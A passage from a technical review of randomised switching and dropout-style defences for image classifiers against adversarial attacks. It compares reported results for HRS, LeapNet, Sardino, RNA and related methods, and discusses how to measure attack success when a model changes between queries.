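| CIFAR-10, CW | 100% | 93.3% | 22.2% |

With nine branches, the CW attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell further, to 12.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.31% with one branch to 78.17%. Most of the gain came from the first four branches, and improvement slowed after five.

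The number of branches alone almost predicts these results. If each perturbation fooled exactly one branch, it would succeed on 20% of submissions with five branches and 11.1% with nine, close to the measured 22.2% and 12.1%. The success rate would also fall steeply at first and then flatten as branches were added, as the measured rate does.

The choice of attack is probably the reason. CW searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label, and on a switching network a perturbation can appear to succeed by fooling only the branch active at the time. The paper reports the number of steps and search rounds but not the confidence setting. The average perturbation length on CIFAR-10 was 0.69, in the range where Zhou and colleagues also found little transfer between separately trained networks. A larger perturbation would probably have fooled several branches at once.

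Wang and colleagues attribute the protection to the spread of the gradients. They computed the gradient for the same image 100 times and plotted its values at individual pixels. With SAP, the values clustered around a single peak. With switched branches, they had several peaks over a wider range, so the gradient from one draw was a poor predictor of the next. If gradients pointed in every direction equally often, following them would be no better than a random walk. Five branches are far from that extreme, and an attacker with white-box access can compute all five gradients separately.

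### Hierarchical random switching

In Block Switching, every path ends in the same upper part. Hierarchical random switching (HRS) removes this shared part by dividing the whole network into blocks and giving each block its own set of branches. For every input, the network randomly picks one branch per block and connects them into a path with the same architecture as the original network.

The designers train the blocks from the bottom up. For two blocks with 30 branches each, the procedure in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* works as follows:

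1. Train 30 complete networks independently, from different random starting weights.
2. Keep their lower blocks as the first 30 branches and freeze the weights.
3. Put 30 new upper blocks, again with random weights, on top of the frozen branches.
4. Train these upper blocks while the lower block switches at random, so that each learns to work with all 30 lower branches.

The last two steps repeat for each additional block. Training time grows with the number of branches, not the number of paths. The 30×30 network takes 60 training runs, although it can form 900 paths.

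Storage follows a simple rule. If each block has N branches, the network stores N copies of every weight, however many blocks there are. The number of blocks affects how many paths there are and how often two of them overlap:

| Structure | Stored branches | Storage, compared with one network | Paths | Chance that two random paths share a branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block, 30 branches | 30 | 30× | 30 | 3.3% |
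| Two blocks, 10×10 | 20 | 10× | 100 | 19.0% |
| Two blocks, 20×20 | 40 | 20× | 400 | 9.8% |
| Two blocks, 30×30 | 60 | 30× | 900 | 6.6% |
| Three blocks, 30×30×30 | 90 | 30× | 27,000 | 9.7% |

Two randomly chosen paths through the 30×30 network have a 1 − (29/30)², or 6.6%, chance of sharing at least one branch. A network with a single block of 30 branches is a pool of 30 whole networks. For the same storage, splitting the network into two blocks multiplies the number of paths by 30 but nearly doubles the chance that two paths share a branch. Splitting it into three gives far more paths but raises that chance further.

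The 900 paths are less varied than their number suggests. According to the method's code page, *Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, 2019), the default split puts all the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer in the first block. The second block contains only the second fully connected layer and the output layer. Each path therefore uses one of just 30 sets of convolutional layers. A perturbation that badly distorts the output of one set could make all 30 paths through it fail.

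Pin-Yu Chen, one of the designers of HRS, acknowledged that it needs extra memory in an interview for the TechTalks article *How randomness can protect neural networks against adversarial attacks* (2019). He argued that any robust model needs more capacity and that engineers who use adversarial training also enlarge their networks. The 30×30 version of HRS, however, stores 30 times the original weights.

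### What HRS achieved against white-box attacks

The HRS paper compared the defence with three that add noise or drop values. The table gives the spread of the input gradients (their mean standard deviation) and the share of PGD attacks that each network resisted, averaged over several perturbation budgets:

| Defence | Gradient spread | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.2% |
| SAP | 0.03 | 29.4% |
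| Dropout at run time, rate 0.7 | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise before convolutional layers | 0.64 | 39.9% |
| HRS, 10×10 | 0.74 | 61.0% |
| HRS, 20×20 | 0.79 | 66.7% |
| HRS, 30×30 | 0.80 | 69.7% |

HRS did much better than the other three, but its smallest version already had most of that advantage. Going from 10×10 to 30×30 triples the storage and raises the average share of attacks resisted by less than nine percentage points. Even the undefended network resisted 29.2% of attacks, because the averages include weak ones.

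At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded against the 30×30 HRS network 51.1% of the time, and CW-PGD, which uses the CW loss inside PGD, succeeded 54.5% of the time. HRS lowered clean accuracy by 0.48 percentage points. In the same paper, adversarial training reduced PGD's success rate to 43.4% at that budget but lowered clean accuracy by 7.11 points. HRS scored far higher on the paper's own defence efficiency score, which divides the gain in resisted attacks by the loss of accuracy.

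Block Switching, with five branches, held CW to a 22.2% success rate, yet PGD succeeded more than half the time against the defence with 900 paths. The main difference is that CW stops at the smallest perturbation that seems to work, whereas nothing in PGD favours using less than its full budget. If each PGD perturbation had fooled only the paths through one lower branch, the success rate would have been about 3%. A perturbation of ordinary size can evidently fool a large share of the paths, as the pool results at high confidence also suggest.

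These experiments used small convolutional networks and targeted white-box attacks. Untargeted attacks would probably have succeeded more often, but an outsider would have had less access to the networks.

### Averaged gradients and a fixed path

The HRS paper also tests two adaptive attacks, which take the switching into account. In the first, the attacker samples several random paths at each step and follows their average gradient. The default on the code page is 10 paths, so this takes ten times as much computation as ordinary PGD. The paper reports that HRS remained effective under the adaptive attacks, while the other randomised defences failed.

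Ten paths may be too few for this test. In the earlier example, with gradient norms of 4, a budget of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.1 between any two paths, averaging 10 gradients lowers the margin of an unused path by 0.46, and averaging 100 lowers it by 0.61. With a cosine of 0.3, the reduction grows only from 0.99 to 1.08. More samples help most when the paths differ most, which is when the defence is supposed to work best. A tester should keep increasing the number of paths until the success rate stops rising. Even then, a failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works, because the average gradient can point in a direction that fools few individual paths.

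In the second test, the attacker switches off the randomness, computes the perturbation on one fixed version of the network and submits it to the randomised network. This works well against dropout and added noise because their random variants all lie close to one base network, which is therefore a good surrogate. HRS has no base network, so the attacker must pick one of its paths. HRS resisted this attack even better than it resisted ordinary white-box attacks.

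The fixed-path test comes closest to a transfer attack, but the surrogate has the same architecture and training data as the paths it is tested against, and sometimes shares a branch with them. The attack's poor result is easy to explain, because it uses the gradients of only one path, while the ordinary white-box attack draws a new path at every step. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with ghost networks, where attacks that used a new network at each step transferred far better than those that used a fixed one. A fair transfer test would attack several paths together, with momentum and image transformations, and then try the resulting images on paths that the attacker had not used.

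An outside attacker could also try to train the central surrogate that HRS lacks. A surrogate trained on labels from many paths should learn roughly the paths' average behaviour. The HRS experiments did not include such an attacker, or any surrogate trained separately from the defence.

Anyone who reuses the published code should check its default settings first. Wang lists a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, 100 steps and a step size of 0.1. If the budget and step size are on the same pixel scale and the attack uses the sign of the gradient, as in the paper's PGD formula, each step is larger than the full width of the allowed range, 0.063. Clipping would then move every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range at every step, so the final image would depend only on the last path drawn and the image at which its gradient was computed. A step size of 1/255 or 2/255 would avoid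 this. The default test also uses only 10 images, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

### Later work on switching

Wang offered pretrained HRS networks to other researchers in 2019 and released two for CIFAR-10 in 2021, but no independent replication or dedicated attack on HRS seems to have followed. The most direct criticism concerns a different threat that the HRS paper also tested, adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker learns an input transformation that makes a classifier do another task, such as reading digits with a CIFAR-10 network. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) objects that the test covered only white-box attackers, which it considers unrealistic.

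*AdvMS* (2020), from the group behind HRS, returns to switching among whole networks. It trains each network in the pool adversarially from different starting weights and draws one at random for each input. With five networks, the success rate of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to about 25%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Adversarial training alone lost 15 points of clean accuracy to reach the same protection. The tests included attacks using gradients averaged over 10 draws, but again none using an outside surrogate.

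Adding a second network brought the largest gain, and each later one added less. Training against larger perturbations also had diminishing returns, which is the paper's argument for combining the two defences. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar benefit from combining them. At k = 20, a pool of ten networks trained on adversarial examples kept 67.1% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 41.7% for ten ordinary networks.

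Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-in-One*, took switching to its extreme. They doubled every one of the 21 convolutional layers in a ResNet-20, which gives 2²¹ paths, or about two million, for only twice the storage. They also trained the paths to have different weaknesses instead of relying on random starting weights. Given two unrelated training images x_s and x_t, the method first finds a slightly altered version of x_s that layer l of path i mistakes for x_t:

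$$x' = \arg\min_z \left\|f_i^l(z) - f_i^l(x_t)\right\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \leq 0.07$$

It then trains the other paths to give x′ the correct label of x_s, so each path learns to resist perturbations that exploit another path's weaknesses. Each training step uses three randomly drawn paths.

Attacks still transferred between the paths, less than between ordinary networks trained separately but far more than between the separate networks of DVERGE, an earlier method with the same training objective. Cai and colleagues attribute this to shared weights, since two random paths have about half their layers in common. The result does not apply directly to the 30×30 HRS network, whose paths overlap much less, but it shows that a huge number of paths does not guarantee diversity. Using three copies of each layer instead of two made individual paths slightly weaker, probably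 because each copy received less training.

Cai and colleagues did use outside surrogates, attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 30 combinations of surrogate, attack and loss. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified all 30 versions correctly. At a budget of 0.03, one path reached 64.1%, and three paths voting together reached 65.9%. However, these results measure the training method and not the switching, because Cai and colleagues had extracted the paths from the larger network, fine-tuned them and fixed them in place. They preferred fixed paths because random switching made clean accuracy fluctuate by one to two percentage points.

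*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) finds robust subnetworks inside a network with random, untrained weights and switches among subnetworks that keep different proportions of the weights. This defence also relies on attacks transferring poorly from one subnetwork to another. They did transfer poorly, but this result again measures transfer between subnetworks of the same defence.

The closest evidence on how attacks using an outsider's surrogate models fare against active switching comes from malware detection. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) queried several switching defences, trained diverse surrogate models on their answers and selected adversarial examples that transferred well among them. On two datasets of Android apps, these examples evaded most defences more than 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for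 simpler surrogate attacks. Most of the switching defences did no better than a single adversarially trained network. Apps and images allow very different perturbations, so the rates do not apply to HRS or Block Switching, but an attacker could use the same procedure against either.

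## Skipping layers, dropping activations and redrawing weights

The largest version of hierarchical random switching (HRS) stores 30 copies of every weight. Other defences keep a single network and change something inside it for each query, such as which values pass between layers, which blocks run or which weights a layer uses. Most of these designs need little extra memory, but their paths share most weights, so a perturbation computed on one path is more likely to fool another.

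### Pruning and dropout

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which did much worse than both Block Switching and HRS in their designers' tests, sets some of the values passed between layers to zero. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. The network makes r random draws from a layer's values, with replacement, and keeps only the values it has drawn at least once. Value h_j has probability p_j at each draw, and the network scales it up if it survives:

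$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad \tilde h_j = \frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^r}$$

Suppose a layer has the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the network makes four draws. The value 4 survives 87% of the time and becomes 4.6, while the value 1 survives 34% of the time and becomes 2.9. Over many queries, each value has the same average as before pruning, so a developer can add SAP to a trained network without retraining it.

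*Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that drops each unit in a chosen layer with the same probability r′, whatever the size of its output, and divides the surviving outputs by 1 − r′. Training also uses dropout in that layer, possibly at a different rate. On MNIST, a run-time rate of 0.5 reduced the success of the CW attack from 100% to 13.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 43.3% of the time against defensive dropout, compared with 77.8% against SAP.

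Dhillon and colleagues had found that dropout gave almost no protection, and suspected that training with dropout teaches all the reduced networks to behave alike. They attacked with FGSM and averaged the gradients over many draws, whereas a lucky draw can easily mislead CW, as in the Block Switching tests. The PGD tests in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* support Dhillon's less favourable result, since run-time dropout resisted only 3.4 percentage points more attacks than an undefended network.

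Because of the rescaling, pruning and dropout also leave the attacker a base network to use as a surrogate, which HRS does not. If the network were linear, the average of its random variants would match the full network exactly. Dhillon and colleagues found that the match is close enough in practice for the pruned network to classify about as well as the original. A surrogate that an outsider trains on the hidden model's labels should therefore come to resemble one ordinary network.

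### LeapNet

In *Dynamic Layer Routing Defense for Real-Time Embedded Vision*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) present LeapNet, a defence for vehicle cameras that skips whole blocks of the network, which also saves computing time. They consider SAP's randomness too weak to withstand attacks on the whole set of random variants.

The design relies on the skip connections in residual networks. If a_n is 1 when block n runs and 0 when it doesn't, the block's output is

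$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n F(x_n, W_n)$$

A skipped block passes its input on unchanged, so the rest of the network still receives usable input. But skipping blocks at random in an ordinary network ruins its accuracy. On KUL, a set of Belgian traffic signs, a ResNet-34 classified 97.7% of unaltered images correctly when it used all its blocks, but only 7% to 10% when it skipped blocks at random.

LeapNet therefore uses a small decision network, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, to choose the blocks. It takes the image as input and outputs a probability p_n of running each block. LeapNet then makes an independent random draw for each block, so the probability of a particular path a is

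$$\pi(a \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n^{a_n}(1-p_n)^{1-a_n}$$

The decision network learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries paths and receives a reward for each:

$$R(a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n a_n\right)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight blocks, a correct answer earns 0 if all of them run, 0.75 if four run and 0.94 if two run. The penalty γ sets how much accuracy matters compared with saving computation. The training loss also includes the entropy H of the block choices, which measures how unpredictable they are:

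$$J = -R(a)\ln \pi(a \mid x) - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[p_n \ln p_n + (1-p_n)\ln(1-p_n)\right]$$

Minimising J makes well-rewarded paths more likely and keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. The paper prints a plus sign before the entropy term, which would make the paths less varied if α were positive, contrary to the term's stated aim. Anyone who reimplements LeapNet should therefore check the sign.

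Ma and colleagues first train the decision network while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. They then train the two networks together, adding the ordinary classification loss, so that the remaining blocks still work when others are missing. This raised accuracy on paths of every length.

A second version, LeapNet-2, also takes a time limit as input. A linear model predicts the average running time from the block probabilities, and training penalises the squared difference between that prediction and the limit. Meeting a limit allows less randomness, and LeapNet-2's accuracy under attack was 0.4 to 10.9 percentage points below the original's. In a road test, it ran every block when the required frame rate was low and skipped every optional block when the rate was very high, so only one path remained in each case. The time available for each sign also falls as more signs come into view,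 so an attacker might be able to make the paths less varied by adding signs to the scene.

### The traffic-sign results

Ma and colleagues compared LeapNet with BlockDrop, an earlier method that also skips blocks but always uses the same path for the same image. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 classifiers on images perturbed with FGSM:

| Dataset | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
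|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | None | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| GTSRB | Fixed paths (BlockDrop) | 85.6% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | Random paths (LeapNet) | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed paths (BlockDrop) | 61.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random paths (LeapNet) | 61.0% | 57.7% |

LeapNet kept 71.6% accuracy on the German traffic signs against the adaptive attack, while BlockDrop fell to 22.3%, lower than the undefended network's accuracy. The attacker in this test knows the defence, but FGSM takes only one step, so the perturbation depends on a single gradient.

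The static attack is closer to a transfer attack. It doesn't adapt to the defence, and the undefended network scores the same in both columns, which suggests that Ma and colleagues computed the static perturbations on that network. Against this attack, fixed paths did 6.4 percentage points better than random ones on traffic signs. Most of the protection against these perturbations must therefore come from skipping blocks and retraining the weights rather than from changing the path between queries.

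The size of LeapNet's advantage under FGSM is also uncertain. In the table, it beats the undefended ResNet-18 on traffic signs by 34.4 percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues report a gain of only 3.5 points under FGSM, and 33.9 under PGD, for the same architecture and dataset. Different perturbation budgets might explain the difference, but Ma and colleagues do not state the budget used for the table.

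The wider tests use FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method, AutoAttack and the Square attack, which searches for a perturbation by random trial instead of following gradients. Ma and colleagues don't describe an attack that averages gradients over several paths, or one that uses an outsider's separately trained surrogate. An attacker doesn't need to know the current path if one perturbation works on most paths. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker who did learn the current path would have no time to use it, because the network classifies the image immediately.

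An attacker could also target the decision network. Its probabilities depend on the image, so a perturbation could push them towards 0 or 1, making the path predictable, or raise the probability of paths that classify the image badly. A white-box test should include such an attack.

LeapNet cut the average time per image on a Jetson Orin, a small computer used in vehicles, from 10.6 to 6.8 milliseconds, or by 35.8%, including the decision network. Its clean accuracy on the German signs was 97.3%, compared with 98.5% for the full ResNet-18, and storage rose from 42.7 to 43.4 megabytes. An operator might choose LeapNet for its speed alone, but being faster doesn't show that it is more secure.

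Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar method, GuSoDrop, in the two-page *Mobile Vision Dynamic Layer Dropping against Adversarial Attacks*. During training, it replaces the yes-or-no draw with Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which adds random noise to the scores for "run" and "skip" and converts the result into a smooth weighting, so gradients can be computed through the random choice. Clean accuracy on GTSRB was 97.7%, and processing time fell by 32.3%. The evaluation is brief and doesn't use an outside surrogate either. Smooth sampling could also help a white-box attacker, who needs gradients through the same random choice.

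### How many paths a random network really has

A ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks, so running or skipping each one independently allows 2⁸ = 256 paths. The number of paths is a poor measure of security if the network uses a few of them most of the time. If each block runs with probability 0.9, for example, the path that runs every block has probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and a perturbation that fools only this path succeeds on 43% of queries.

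The entropy in LeapNet's training loss gives a better count. The effective number of paths is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H(p)}$$

This is the number of equally likely paths that would be just as unpredictable. At a probability of 0.9, each block contributes 0.325 to the entropy, so eight blocks give 2.60 and the effective number is e^2.60, or about 13. The table shows how quickly variety disappears as the probability rises:

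| Probability of running each block | Share of the most common path | Effective number of paths | Chance that two queries use the same path | Average number of blocks that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 256 | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | 133 | 1.3% | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 13 | 20.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | 5 | 45.0% | 0.8 |

These probabilities are illustrative, and a trained LeapNet can assign a different probability to each block. A tester with access to the decision network can use its outputs to calculate the effective number for every test image. The lowest values matter more than the average because an attacker can choose which images to submit.

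The paths are less varied than even the effective number suggests. At a probability of 0.9, two random paths differ on average in only 1.4 of the eight blocks, and the blocks they share have identical weights. The most common path is also the complete ResNet-18, a standard architecture that an outsider would probably try first as a surrogate. Thirteen such paths would be much easier to fool together than 13 separately trained networks.

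### Sardino: new weights for every frame

*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) trains a generator that turns random numbers into the complete weights of a small traffic-sign classifier. Generating one classifier takes about 0.1 milliseconds on a vehicle computer, so the system can replace its whole set of classifiers for every video frame. The classifiers vote, and the system accepts the majority answer only if enough of them agree. Otherwise it passes the image to a person.

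The generated classifiers are accurate. Among 100,000 of them, accuracy on the German signs ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained in the usual way. Song and colleagues train the generator with two losses. One is the classification error, and the other rewards variation among the generated weights θ:

$$J_{\text{div}} = e^{-\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}$$

Weight variation is a doubtful measure of diversity here, as it is for the pools of Zhou and colleagues. While training the generator, Song and colleagues also train a second network to produce perturbations that fool the classifiers.

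They tested Sardino against an outsider who has the training data but not the generator. The outsider trains one surrogate and uses it to compute four kinds of attack. Two tailor the perturbation to each image (FGSM and CW), while the other two look for one perturbation or sticker that works on many images. The results below are for a setting that sends about 2% of ordinary images to a person:

| Attack | Fooled the surrogate | Stopped by Sardino |
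|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| CW | 100% | 97.5% |
| Universal perturbation | 45.0% | 91.5% |
| Adversarial sticker | 33.1% | 88.2% |

This is one of the few tests of a randomised network that uses an outside surrogate, but it combines the effects of several defences. An attack counts as stopped if the vote is correct or if Sardino passes the image to a person. Song and colleagues assume that this person is always right, but in a vehicle in traffic there may be nobody available to check the image. The sticker attack also failed on two thirds of images even against the surrogate, so the 88.2% for that attack is less impressive than it looks.

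Because this outsider never interacts with Sardino, a fixed, secret set of classifiers should do about as well on average. Renewing the weights matters when an attacker can steal or learn about the current set. When Song and colleagues gave the attacker the classifiers in use, the attack succeeded 52% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. It succeeded much less often when the attacker had the generator but had to attack a different set of classifiers drawn from it.

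The outside attacker in this test was fairly weak, using one surrogate and no momentum or image transformations. The classifiers had only two convolutional layers. Ma and colleagues report that the computing resources needed to generate weights rise steeply with network size, and they kept Sardino's small classifier when they compared it with LeapNet, which ran on a ResNet-18. LeapNet's higher accuracy in most of those tests may therefore be partly due to its larger network.

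### Randomness inside the weights

Defensive tensorization makes smaller changes to the weights of an ordinary network. Bulat, Kossaifi and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive Tensorization*, store each convolutional layer's weights W as a core array G and four matrices U, one for each dimension of the layer (its filters, its input channels, and the height and width of each filter). For every query, they randomly delete entries from the core before rebuilding the weights:

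$$\tilde W = (G \times_1 M_1 \times_2 M_2 \times_3 M_3 \times_4 M_4) \times_1 U_1 \times_2 U_2 \times_3 U_3 \times_4 U_4$$

The symbol ×ₖ means multiplication along dimension k. Each M is a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. A core entry is kept only if the matching diagonal entry is 1 in all four matrices, which happens 66% of the time when θ = 0.9. Since every weight is a mixture of many core entries, deleting one core entry changes many weights slightly instead of setting a few to zero.

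On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with θ = 0.8 kept 42.9% accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 8/255, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. Clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 90.1%. AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 37.5%.

Bulat and colleagues also computed perturbations on the full network and tested them on the randomised one with θ = 0.9. PGD left 74.1% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 28.1% when the attack used the randomised network directly. The full network was therefore a poor surrogate for its own random variants, which is surprising if they all lie close to it. As in the fixed-path test of HRS, the likely reason is that the attack used the gradients of only one network. A tester should try both the base network and the random variants before concluding that an attack on the base has failed.

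The paper also tests an attack that combines gradients over up to 20 random variants per step. Its best model kept 54.9% accuracy at 8/255. If that is the adversarially trained version, which kept 75.4% under the standard PGD test, the stronger attack lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Part of the drop could come from the number of steps, which rose from ten to 500.

A separate black-box test gives more direct evidence about transfer. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10:

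| Budget | FGSM, ordinary network | FGSM, tensorized | PGD, ordinary network | PGD, tensorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.4% | 89.5% | 95.4% | 89.5% |
| 2/255 | 94.2% | 87.4% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| 8/255 | 87.8% | 87.1% | 82.3% | 85.2% |
| 16/255 | 79.1% | 83.3% | 59.9% | 83.4% |

The ordinary network did better at 2/255 and slightly better under FGSM at 8/255, although Bulat and colleagues state that their method is more robust in every case. Their method shows a large gain only at 16/255, and even that may not come from the randomness, because the clean accuracy of 89.5% matches that of the version that also had adversarial training. A fair comparison would give both networks the same training.

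*Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, by Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), instead multiplies the values entering a layer by random weights. Each weight has a trainable mean μ and spread σ:

$$W = \mu + \sigma\delta, \qquad \delta \sim N(0,1)$$

Each new draw of δ gives a different network, but training tends to remove this randomness because a predictable layer makes classification easier. When the researchers trained σ without limits, it shrank almost to zero. They therefore derived a lower limit on the total spread, intended to make gradients from different draws dissimilar, and an upper limit to protect clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the lower limit kept 69.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 54.6% without it.

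Accuracy depended a good deal on the placement of the random weights. Randomising the feature channels entering the first convolutional layer worked best, with 83.7% accuracy on clean images and 69.3% under PGD. Randomising the channels leaving that layer gave 78.1% and 59.1%. Doing both gave 72.7% and 49.5%, so adding more randomness can reduce accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

### Random Normalization Aggregation

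Random Normalization Aggregation (RNA) is designed to make attacks transfer poorly between paths. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*. It varies the normalisation layers, which bring the values in a network to a standard scale:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{y - m}{s} + \beta$$

Batch normalisation takes the mean m and standard deviation s from averages recorded during training, while instance normalisation calculates them from the current image, separately for each feature channel. Suppose a channel had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the current image. With γ = 1 and β = 0, batch normalisation turns a value of 6 into 1.5, and instance normalisation turns it into 1.

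RNA keeps both kinds of normalisation at every normalisation layer and picks one at random, while the convolutional weights stay the same. The ResNet-18 in the experiments has 20 such layers, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible paths. If both kinds are equally likely, the effective number of paths is also about a million, and two random paths differ at ten layers on average.

Dong and colleagues based their choice of these two kinds on the *TRS* bound, which is lowest for smooth networks with dissimilar gradients. They calculated that, other things being equal, normalising small groups of channels within one image makes the loss smoother than using recorded averages does. They also measured gradients and found that they differed more between batch and instance normalisation than between two kinds that both use recorded averages. The measurements are stronger evidence than the calculation,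 which assumes that both networks have the same gradient just after the normalisation layer. That is unlikely once they process the image differently.

Training uses the same idea. At each step, the researchers compute a PGD perturbation on one random path and train another random path to classify the perturbed image correctly. Ma, Dong and Xu train their random weights similarly, using one draw for the attack and another for the weight update.

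Results from different versions of RNA support the view that having many paths is not enough for robustness. A version that chose between batch and instance normalisation kept 60.7% accuracy under PGD. A version with many more types of normalisation to choose from at each layer, and therefore far more paths, kept only 46.4%, and its clean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 61.7%. A version that chose between group and layer normalisation, which are closely related, kept 46.7% under PGD, less than the 52.2% of a fixed network with batch normalisation.

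The table compares RNA and random weight sampling with that fixed network. All three are adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, and the budget for PGD and AutoAttack is 8/255:

| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 81.8% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| RNA | 84.3% | 60.7% | 65.6% | 76.7% |
| Random weight sampling | 83.7% | 69.5% | 73.6% | 82.5% |

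Both random networks did better under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and is the stronger test on the fixed network. This suggests that AutoAttack did not work properly on the random networks. It normally stops on an image once a perturbation succeeds, and on a random network a perturbation can succeed on one draw but fail on others, so the search can end too early. DeepFool has a similar weakness because it looks for minimal perturbations. The PGD column is therefore the safest of the three to cite.

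The PGD results also overstate robustness. The published procedure for random weight sampling draws one set of weights, uses it for every step of the attack and then tests the image on another set. RNA's procedure likewise attacks one random path and tests on another. Fixing the weights or path during the attack weakens it, as the ghost-network experiments showed, and neither paper describes a test that averages gradients over many draws.

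RNA's own transfer measurements show that its paths still have much in common. When two paths differed at ten of the 20 layers, a perturbation computed on one reduced the other's accuracy to 61.1% on average. If the misclassified images included those the second path already got wrong without an attack, the perturbation fooled about 28% of the images that path would otherwise have classified correctly, compared with 36% for a white-box attack on the fixed network. On that assumption, having a million paths reduced the success of a basic attack computed on a single path by about a quarter.

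## Measuring transfer to a model that changes between queries

A fixed classifier gives a perturbed image the same label every time, so one query per image is enough to measure transfer. A classifier that changes between queries can label the same image correctly on one query and wrongly on the next, so each perturbed image has its own error probability. Published success rates summarise these probabilities differently, and the same set of images can have a success rate of 0% or more than 90%, depending on the summary.

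### Four measures of success

Let pᵢ be the probability that a fresh query on perturbed image i returns a wrong label. A tester with N images can report:

- success on one draw, the share of images that receive a wrong label when the tester queries each of them once
- average success, the mean of the pᵢ, estimated from many queries per image
- success at least once in n tries, the average chance that n queries on an image include at least one error
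- success against a majority vote, the share of images for which the most common label over many draws is wrong.

For independent draws, the second and third measures are

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad S_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

In the Block Switching experiments of Wang and colleagues, the CW attack succeeded 22.2% of the time against five branches. That was a targeted white-box attack, but the number serves to show how much the measures can differ. If every image has a 22.2% chance of failing, ten independent tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.778¹⁰, or 92%. If 22.2% of the images always fail and the rest never do, repetition adds nothing. Both cases have the same average, as do the two in between:

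| Distribution of errors | Average success | At least once in ten tries | Majority vote of many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image fails 22.2% of the time | 22.2% | 91.9% | 0% |
| One image in ten always fails, the others 13.6% of the time | 22.2% | 79.0% | 10.0% |
| Half the images fail 44.4% of the time, the others never | 22.2% | 49.9% | 0% |
| 22.2% of images always fail, the others never | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

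The Block Switching figures suggest that each perturbation fools about one branch in five, which would put that defence close to the top row. The calculation also assumes that the system draws a new path for every query. If a system keeps the same path for an hour, ten submissions within that hour count as one try.

Many papers report attack success on one draw of the defence's randomness. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) calls this practice statistically invalid for defences that purify images with a diffusion model, because one draw cannot reveal an image's error probability. This is true for individual images, but single draws still give an unbiased estimate of average success over a test set if each image gets its own draw. The estimate is very noisy when the test set is small. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du,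 Hill and Cai, 2026) tested a purification defence three times on the same 60 images. With one draw per image, robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 draws per image combined into one prediction, it was 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%.

Combining draws reduces the noise but also changes what the test measures, because the result is close to a majority vote. A vote helps the defender on images the model misclassifies less than half the time and helps the attacker on the rest. In Du and colleagues' results, going from one draw to 50 raised one purification defence's accuracy from 70.0% to 77.7% under a weaker attack, but lowered another's from 41.6% to 35.5% under a stronger one. A tester should therefore report the vote's accuracy only if the deployed system votes, or as a separate figure.

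The number of tries an evaluation should allow the attacker depends on the application. Kassis and colleagues discuss a measure that counts an image as broken if it is misclassified on any of N random draws of the network. N is usually 10, assuming that a login system would block the attacker after that many tries. They point out that an attacker can resubmit an image indefinitely to a system that keeps no record of earlier attempts, such as a spam filter. Any image with a non-zero chance of being misclassified will eventually succeed against such a system.

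### Why repeated tries favour the attacker

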